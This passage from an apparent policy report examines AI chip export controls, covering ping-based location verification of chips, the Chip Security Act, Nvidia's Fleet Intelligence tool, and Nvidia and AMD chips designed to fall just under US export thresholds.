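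A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer. A commentary in the Washington Examiner points out that interference only widens the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. Putting a relay computer next to the landmark server would not help either, because the relay lacks the key and would have to forward the number to the real chip in China and wait for the answer.

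The value of a check depends on how far the server is from the nearest place where the chip is not allowed. The table uses rough distances to mainland China or Hainan. The last column is for a very cautious regulator who assumes that signals travel at the speed of radio links, close to 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10 ms reply only shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

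| Landmark server | Distance to China | Reply must beat (200 km per ms) | Reply must beat (300 km per ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms | 5 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |

A server in Singapore leaves plenty of room for network delays, but one in Taipei leaves almost none. The Taipei server could not clear a lawful chip 300 km away in southern Taiwan, so Taiwan would need a server close to each large data centre. Using several servers also narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system in which a chip exchanges pings with a dozen or more servers.

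*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls ping-based tracking "relatively low precision". It can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data centre it is in within a Malaysian city. Satellite positioning would be more exact, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

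Looking up a machine's internet address is a much weaker test. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on addresses that appeared to be in China. It cautioned that a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). A smuggler could also use a proxy to give a chip in China a Malaysian address.

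### What a reply proves

A prompt, correctly signed reply proves that something holding the chip's key, normally the chip itself, was within the maximum distance at that moment. But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer pings while the chip worked in China. If every chip had a different key, the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times for a large shipment. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead of keys. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

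The chip's owner might also try to remove the check by reinstalling an older version of the firmware, the chip's built-in software. H100s appear to have some protection against this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes that protection as probably too weak. If it is, a secure system could need new chips.

A chip that doesn't respond to a ping is harder to judge than one that responds late, because it may be in China, broken, switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. IAPS acknowledges that pings reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. In the Super Micro case, a ping test would have exposed the dummy servers because they could not have signed a challenge, but the buyer could still have claimed that the real servers were still in their boxes. To counter that excuse, a rule would need to set a deadline for every chip's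 first response.

A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its owner rents it to a different customer. The location check gives the same result for both customers.

### Inspections, video and sworn statements

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the methods for verifying a chip's location in September 2026. They concluded that pings and physical inspections were the two best, and that pings were more cost-effective. They thought the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

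| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which machines are in the building that day | Buyers can prepare for the visit | High for each visit |
| Remote video inspection | What the camera shows | Buyers can stage or fake the footage | Lower than a visit |
| Ping | That the chip's key is within a certain distance | Silent chips and extracted keys | Low for each check once the servers exist |
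| Company attestation | What the company is prepared to state | The company may be mistaken or dishonest | Lowest |

IAPS recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports because they are labour-intensive. It also warns that a buyer could use AI to fake a video feed.

A ping network would be cheap compared with the goods it protects. Transformer reports IAPS's estimate that it would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of setting up a scheme and running it for several years below $1 million. Even the highest of these figures is about the price of 28 AI servers at $450,000 each.

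At an assumed $20,000 each, the same $12.5 million would pay for 625 inspections, enough to visit 200 large data centres about three times a year. With pings, by contrast, a server can check every connected chip every hour. Inspectors can also use the results to decide where to look. If a customer has 10,000 chips and only 9,000 respond, an inspector can ask to see the other 1,000.

Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed show how unreliable a company's assurances can be. When Nvidia said in 2025 that all of Megaspeed's hardware was in place, it cited visits to 12 sites in three countries. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia sabía* (2026), the inventory Nvidia had given the government left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia later said it had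 found the missing chips in other warehouses, but did not say how many or where.

The omission may have been an honest mistake, since server makers had handled those sales. Pings would have reduced that problem, because a chip holds the same key whoever sells it. Nvidia could have counted the chips that responded from Megaspeed's sites without relying on its partners' records.

Deliveries also continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, concluded that Nvidia had at times flouted its own block list, but the chips may instead have come from a server maker's existing stock.

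### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House six days later (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). One of the Democrats, Bill Foster, a physicist from Illinois, had been working on the idea for some time. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification.

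One of the House sponsors, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to that year's defence bill. The text published by the House Rules Committee would make the commerce secretary require location verification before a company exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The technology would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill becomes law. Exporters would also have to promptly report credible information that a chip has been diverted. CSIS says the Senate bill would also make them report evidence of tampering or unauthorized use.

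The bill allows alternatives to pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, lists three options, which are facility inspections, company attestations and pings. This flexibility would help data centres that keep their chips offline for security. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says they could use periodic audits instead of pings. But if the Commerce Department accepted attestations from everyone, the law would add little to the assurances Nvidia already gave about Megaspeed.

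If companies persuaded the department that secure pings were not yet "feasible", they might be able to comply with paperwork and occasional visits. The same word weakens their case against the bill as a whole, because the bill could not require them to use technology that does not exist.

The duty to report diversion could matter more to a vendor than the cost of the technology, because a vendor that learned its chips had been diverted could no longer refuse further orders without telling the government why.

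The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November, it was one of three chip-security measures the Senate was considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Foster said the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had increased his colleagues' support, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

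Even if the law passed, the US government might not use it well. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification only makes sense if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips. The administration has since opened the way for H200 sales to China, which lends his concern some weight.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Taipei Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 Nvidia published a blog post in English and Chinese arguing that backdoors and kill switches would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*.

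Nvidia's warning about kill switches does not apply to the Chip Security Act, which does not require them. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause in the bill that excludes kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A ping system for verifying location also does not need to be secret or have access to the customer's data.

The objection is stronger against the measures that might follow a location requirement. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting, although he accepted that this would be technically harder than locating them, according to a copy of the report on SemiWiki.

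Such a licence would address a major weakness of pings, which is that under the Chip Security Act a smuggled chip that never answers can go on working in China. If the chip needed a licence to run, its new owner could not keep using it by ignoring the landmark servers. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a lawful data centre, by mistake or in a political dispute, and a hacker who broke into the licensing system might be able to do the same. An early IAPS paper on location verification discussed remotely locking down or slowing chips as a future option, so Nvidia and its customers have some reason to see a harmless location check as a step towards remote control.

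Nvidia's lobbyists also warned congressional staff that location tracking would create new cyber vulnerabilities. Added software can have flaws. In October 2026, Lava disclosed that a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool, let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in. Nvidia fixed it. Some operators had also left the tool open to the internet, so outsiders could read the models and identifiers of their chips. The risk is therefore real, but customers already accept it when they use monitoring software to manage their chips.

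### China's objections and customers' trust

The blog post appeared a week after Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. The officials said they were concerned about the US proposal to equip exported chips with tracking and positioning functions. Nvidia denied that the H20 had backdoors.

The summons is good evidence for Nvidia's claim that a tracking mandate could reduce its lawful sales. Chinese regulators can discourage companies from buying American chips, and when President Trump announced that he would allow H200 exports, analysts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy them amid the heightened scrutiny, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. But the Chinese government benefits from smuggled chips and wants domestic chipmakers to grow, so its objection is poor evidence that the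 technology is unsafe.

Nvidia is also concerned about customers in other countries. Transformer describes the argument that governments and companies might distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, which would defeat the American aim of making the world rely on US technology. Huawei's chips were far behind in quality and scale when Transformer published its article, so few buyers had a good alternative, but the risk would grow if Chinese chips improved.

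A ping gives only a rough distance, so it exposes less than customers may fear. Nvidia has also decided to require foreign cloud companies to use its own tool, which suggests that it does not expect most of them to leave. These companies might trust Nvidia with location data more readily than they would trust the US government, but under the new requirement they will use the tool to show US officials where their chips are.

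### Whether chip companies can do it

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it could not meet the requirement to locate its chips, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. It said compliance would require entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to spoof. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reports that, according to one former staffer, a committee had spent six months countering what Nvidia told other offices.

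The industry's trade groups were more measured. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking rules. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the SIA called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

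Foster gave MIT Technology Review a very different account on 12 November 2026. He said the Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had told him the company could implement the safeguards, and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in presenting it as feasible. He said he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily.

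Other evidence makes his account plausible. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Researchers have demonstrated the technique on H100s using ordinary servers rented from Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate which country a chip was in, but three months later its trade association was still calling the requirements untested.

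These examples mostly involve owners who want to know where their chips are. A mandate has to work even when the owner is trying to cheat, which requires protected keys, secure firmware and a way to handle chips that don't report. Nvidia's engineers may have told Foster that they could do basic location verification while its lobbyists doubted that the result would be secure. The SIA also represents companies that may be less prepared than Nvidia. But these doubts would justify calling location verification "imperfect" and don't explain the claim that it is "infeasible".

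Estimates of the time needed vary with the level of security. The bill allows 180 days after enactment. IAPS has estimated that a system could take as little as six months, and Mulligan's article for AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would need only a firmware update because the chips already have the communication hardware. James Petrie of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the chips already contain the necessary key as well. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years for ping-based tracking, and major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. Six months may be enough for a system that catches careless smugglers, but it is optimistic for one that can resist a government.

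The trade groups also argued that companies should validate the technology at global scale before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because nobody will deploy it at that scale unless required to. A trial at the largest data centres in Southeast Asia would be a reasonable compromise. It would test the system where diversion is a serious concern and show how often lawful chips fail to respond.

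### Fleet Intelligence

The software that Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 became Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring large numbers of chips. When Reuters reported on it in December that year, it was an optional update that customers could install, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location. Nvidia said the tool was for monitoring the "health and inventory" of a customer's chips. The company confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

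Nvidia published technical details of its Fleet Intelligence tool on 11 May 2026 and made it generally available that month. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that a program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so outsiders can inspect what it collects. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also confirms cryptographically that the components are genuine and correctly configured. The H100 and H200, which feature in several smuggling cases, are Hopper chips.

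On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. These companies will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

Nvidia also said that day that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery and was applying the new US rules on remote access worldwide. It supports legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis. The new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, and the board's new committee on export controls will meet at least quarterly, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*.

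More compliance staff may be as important as new executives. The New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team. If 1 percent of 100,000 monitored chips stopped reporting in a month, that team would have to inquire about 1,000 chips, most of which would probably have ordinary faults.

The change shows that Nvidia can require tracking when it wants to. It may prefer its own tool to a legal mandate for a practical reason: a company can fix problems in its software faster than regulators can amend a rule. Using its own tool also lets Nvidia choose which customers to cover and what to do about a missing chip. This preference is consistent with wanting better information about its customers without an automatic duty to give it to the government.

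### What remains voluntary

The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so the company can relax or withdraw it. It does not apply to other chip designers, and the announcement does not extend it to every buyer of Nvidia's products. Neoclouds outside the United States must use the tool, but the property company in the Florida case would not obviously have qualified as a neocloud. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as covering only "some" overseas AI cloud providers.

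Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Trading Center points out that nobody can calculate what share of the relevant chips this is without knowing the total. The share is probably small, since US officials reportedly believe that smugglers alone have taken more than 100,000 chips to China. Owners choose whether to install the software, so the chips most worth finding are unlikely to be covered.

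Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It also has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could refuse to supply them, though server makers might still sell them chips from stock.

BIS can check the results when it audits a customer, but the announcement does not give it continuous access to Nvidia's data. Journalists and independent researchers cannot verify how many chips have stopped responding. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would still do most of the checking themselves, but an exporter with credible information about a diverted chip would be legally required to report it.

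## Chips designed to stay under the export limits

Chip designers can also reach Chinese buyers lawfully, by altering a chip until the export rules no longer restrict it. Nvidia and its American rival AMD have both done this openly and with the US government's knowledge. In 2022 and again in 2023, Nvidia responded to new limits within weeks with chips that fell just below them. By 2026, officials were writing limits to fit existing chips.

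### How the rules measure a chip

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined the two measures that still apply. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of a computation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles it because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, then, TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. Nvidia's A100, its best AI chip until 2022, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

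312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion operations, which gives the same TPP. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest counts. Many data sheets also advertise a higher speed with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. The rule excludes sparsity, so a TPP calculated from the advertised speed can be twice the correct figure.

The second measure is performance density:

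performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The applicable die area is the total area of the chip's processing silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, including any part the designer has switched off. The A100 has a die of 826 mm², so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04.

The table applies both formulas to Nvidia's chips. The speeds and areas come from Nvidia's specifications, except those for the L20 and L2, which come from trade press reports.

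| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100, H800 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.68 |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.73 |

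### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits. Its processing speed had to be equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800, which the A100 exceeded by 4 percent. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

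Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's link to other chips from 600 to 400 GB/s and leaving its processing speed unchanged. It announced the A800 about a month after the export rule. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, cutting the link from 900 to 400 GB/s to make the H800 for China.

The slower link slows the training of large models, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results, but it affects only part of the work. If chips normally spend 90 percent of their time computing and 10 percent waiting for data, the waiting takes 1.5 times as long with the A800, and the whole job takes 5 percent longer. With the H800, the waiting takes 2.25 times as long and the job takes 12.5 percent longer. Good engineers can reduce the loss by having the chips compute while they wait. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

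The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that some chips below its first export limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 had complied with those limits while keeping most of the capability the limits were meant to restrict.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

National Law Review reported that the October 2023 rule dropped the link speed test and kept the old performance threshold. That was enough to restrict the A800 and H800. BIS also added a performance density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, a 300 mm² chip with the A100's density would have a TPP of about 1,812, well below the 4,800 threshold, but three of them would outperform an A100.

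The limits are easiest to understand from the side of a designer who wants to avoid them:

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Density at which the 2023 limits do not apply | Chips designed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any | L2 |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 | H20, L20 |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 | None of Nvidia's chips above |
| 4,800 or more | None | None |

Nvidia responded with three new chips (Bloomberg, 2023), which TweakTown identifies as the H20, L20 and L2. The L2 is just below the TPP limit of 1,600, the L20 just below the density limit of 3.2, and the H20 just below the TPP limit of 2,400. Nvidia had planned to launch the H20 on 16 November 2023, one day before most of the new rule took effect, but later delayed the launch.

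A company could hardly design a chip from scratch in a month. Nvidia made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 and disabled most of its computing power. It used a large die for such a slow chip because of the density limit. At a TPP of 2,368, a density below 3.2 requires more than 740 mm² of silicon. The rule therefore made the workaround expensive, since Nvidia had to use a full-size die to deliver 15 percent of the H100's speed.

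The export rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This helps only a little in training, where the H20 is limited by its slow arithmetic, but it helps a lot in running a finished language model, because the chip has to read the whole model from memory to produce each word or part of a word.

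The H20 can read a 70-billion-parameter model that fills 70 GB from memory in 17.5 milliseconds, while the H100 takes 20.9, so with one user the H20 is about 19 percent faster. A chip can serve several users with each reading, but each user adds about 140 billion operations. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so each user adds about 0.47 milliseconds of calculation, and the H20 loses its lead at around 44 simultaneous users. The example ignores the memory that long conversations take up, but it shows how a chip with 15 percent of the H100's TPP could be competitive at some of the work Chinese companies wanted it for.

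BIS had also created an exception for chips in a middle range of performance. Exporters could send these to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to review each case and could refuse. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below this range as well, so it did not have to notify the bureau.

### Gaming cards and AMD's MI308

The 2023 rule treats consumer chips more leniently. The limits do not apply to a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. Baker McKenzie describes this as an exclusion for certain high-end gaming chips.

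Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of 5,285. In December 2023, HotHardware's *US Issues Apparent Warning To NVIDIA Over Redesigned Chip Shipments To China* reported rumours of a "Dragon Edition" for China. Nvidia released it at the end of that month as the RTX 4090D, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of 4,707. The exclusion depends partly on how the seller markets the card, which doesn't affect what a buyer can do with it. Four of these cards in one computer have more computing power than an H100, though they are much worse at sharing data.

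AMD made its own chip for China, the MI308, a slower version of its MI300X. The density rule counts the total area of processing silicon in a package, which helps a company like AMD that builds each processor from many dies. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 is below the density limit of 1.6 if it contains more than about 2,940 mm² of processing silicon. A package of several dies can approach that area, though no single die can come close.

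### The H20 licence and Nvidia's charge

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 without changing the published limits. It told Nvidia by letter that the company would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had preserved both features in the H20. AMD also needed a licence for the MI308.

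Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, after warning that the charge could reach $5.5 billion. In the same quarter, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. AMD warned of a charge of about $800 million. Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, but its charge was almost 18 times the $252 million that Applied Materials paid for breaking them.

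The charge was large because a chip made for one country has few other buyers. Customers outside China could buy an H100, so they had little reason to want an H20. In the model of a seller's incentives, the chance of resale was close to zero. A company with a large stock of chips designed to stay under the limits therefore has an unusually strong reason to keep the government from changing the rules.

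The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20's security and discouraged purchases, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

### The H200 and the 25 percent fee

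On 8 December 2025, President Trump went much further, announcing that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra's summary. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, which the government had restricted eight months earlier.

To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data-centre services company, lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X with 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s. AMD's own specification of 1,307 trillion operations gives the MI325X a slightly higher TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 percent below the limit. Officials appear to have chosen the TPP limit so that the MI325X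 would qualify.

The conditions leave little room for another chip made only for China. For each chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security caps the total computing power a seller can export to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers, so a chip with no American sales would have a quota of zero. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the seller must explain any changes to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, would fail these conditions, but the much faster H200 can meet them.

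The rule doesn't mention the 25 percent fee. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, the government collects it as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The laboratory tests give Nvidia a reason to bring the chips to the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the fee on import.

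According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far. China was now the main obstacle to sales. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company.

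In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. A 25 percent charge on the full amount would be $600 million. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Nvidia has given no reason and has not said whether the halt is permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

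Both outlets relay a Reuters report, which found that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, several times the Hopper sales to China that Nvidia had reported. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the count is too high.

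US policy may explain why the chips were in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. Under the January rule, BIS still presumes it will deny licences for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. Washington was therefore unlikely to let Chinese buyers install the chips outside China, and the buyers needed Beijing's permission to bring them home.

At the start of December 2026, then, the H200 was eligible for sale to China but Nvidia was not shipping it.

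### Who helped write the conditions

Chip companies had long influenced the limits. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, to revise the numbers. Such consultation is normal and often necessary, because the government needs engineers to tell it what a limit would cover.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress on 2 December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed H200 conditions with Nvidia early that year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views. They suggested edits, and Teter passed on their position in a call with US agencies. Kessler had asked him to join the call, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the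 department adopted any of the edits.

A regulator might reasonably ask buyers whether they could carry out planned customer checks, but Nvidia was relaying these buyers' views, and both it and the buyers wanted as few conditions as possible. Three people told The Information that Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A seller can gain more by lobbying for a higher limit than by redesigning a chip, because a higher limit lets it sell an existing chip at full speed.

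### The argument over redesigned chips

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, criticised chips designed around the export limits at a defence conference on 2 December 2023, six weeks after the second rule. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" and the new chip still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Fortune (2023) reports that she singled out Nvidia. She told the chip executives present that protecting national security mattered more than short-term revenue, and asked for more money for export control.

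She argues from the purpose of the rules. The government wanted to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, and the numerical limits were only a means of doing so. A chip that provides nearly the same ability with a lower score defeats that purpose even if it is legal.

Nvidia replied that it was following "the government's clear guidelines" and working on products that complied with them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). This defence is reasonable because a company needs to know what it will be allowed to sell before it spends billions of dollars on stock, and limits are published for that purpose. The government also never said it wanted to end all AI chip sales to China. BIS described its approach as "calibrated" and said it had tried to avoid undue interference with trade.

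The government's record makes Raimondo's threat less credible. The Economist's *Why America’s controls on sales of AI tech to China* called the threat "bombastic". The first round of redesigned chips was on sale for most of a year before BIS restricted them. The H20 remained unrestricted for 16 months after her speech, and the Biden administration left office without acting on it. Officials who considered the H20 unacceptable could have sent Nvidia a letter in early 2024, before the company built up billions of dollars of inventory.

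Jensen Huang argued more broadly that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors, above all Huawei. Kessler later defended the H200 decision on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

This argument is plausible, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will probably buy more from Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips. But it leaves out the computing power that a lawful sale gives China now. It also depends on Beijing letting Nvidia compete if Washington did. In 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Nvidia's supporters can answer that Beijing learned to distrust foreign suppliers from years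 of American restrictions. Both explanations may be true, and we cannot tell from events since 2022 what China would have done without the restrictions.

### Lawful redesign and tolerance of smuggling

Redesigning a chip to stay under the export limits is very different from ignoring signs of smuggling. Nvidia did not hide what the H20 was or which country it was for, and BIS could end the sales at any time. A smuggler's supplier helps to break the law, knowingly or not, and officials may not learn of the sale for years. The H20 is therefore no evidence that Nvidia tolerated diversion, since a company could sell every chip the law allows and still be strict about the ones it forbids.

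The design-arounds show how precisely Nvidia can follow a rule. The H20 and RTX 4090D are 1.3 and 1.9 percent below their respective TPP limits, and the L20 is about 2 percent below its density limit. There is no public evidence that Nvidia misstated a specification to qualify. Its duty to watch for smuggling is much vaguer, with no numerical threshold for how many inspections are enough or when a buyer is too suspicious. Nvidia relied on partners' reports and partial inspections to watch for smuggling.

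Part of the difference is that a designer has full control over its chip but very little over what its customers' customers do. Money probably matters too, since designing chips to fit just under the limits opened a market worth billions of dollars, while tracking them closely would mostly have brought the company bad news. In both cases Nvidia did the most where the government could check the result and the company could profit.

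Vendors have designed chips to stay under the export limits, which is a reason to give them measurable duties, provided that regulators choose the measure carefully. Nvidia kept the A800's processing speed when the rule allowed it to reduce the speed of the link between chips instead, and it kept the H20's memory bandwidth when the rule limited only computing power. A rule on location verification could have a similar weakness. If it required 95 percent of chips to answer a ping, a seller might reach 96 percent and make no effort to find the rest. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would leave 4,000 unaccounted for, and smuggled chips would be the least likely to answer.

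## What producers did in other trades when sales were restricted or banned

Governments have tried before to make companies keep their own products away from forbidden buyers. The companies' records in four trades (cigarettes, prescription opioids, ozone-damaging refrigerants and chemicals with military uses) suggest when they will help. The cases differ on three conditions:

- whether the producer had a substitute to sell;
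- whether it had to pay for each diverted unit;
- how much legal trade remained.

A producer that sells a substitute for the restricted product loses a sale whenever a customer buys smuggled goods instead. A producer without a substitute usually earns as much from a diverted unit as from any other, unless someone penalizes it for the diversion. It is harder to predict how a company's remaining legal trade affects its behavior, because the company may protect that trade either by cooperating with the authorities or by hiding a scandal from them.

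### How cigarette makers supplied smugglers

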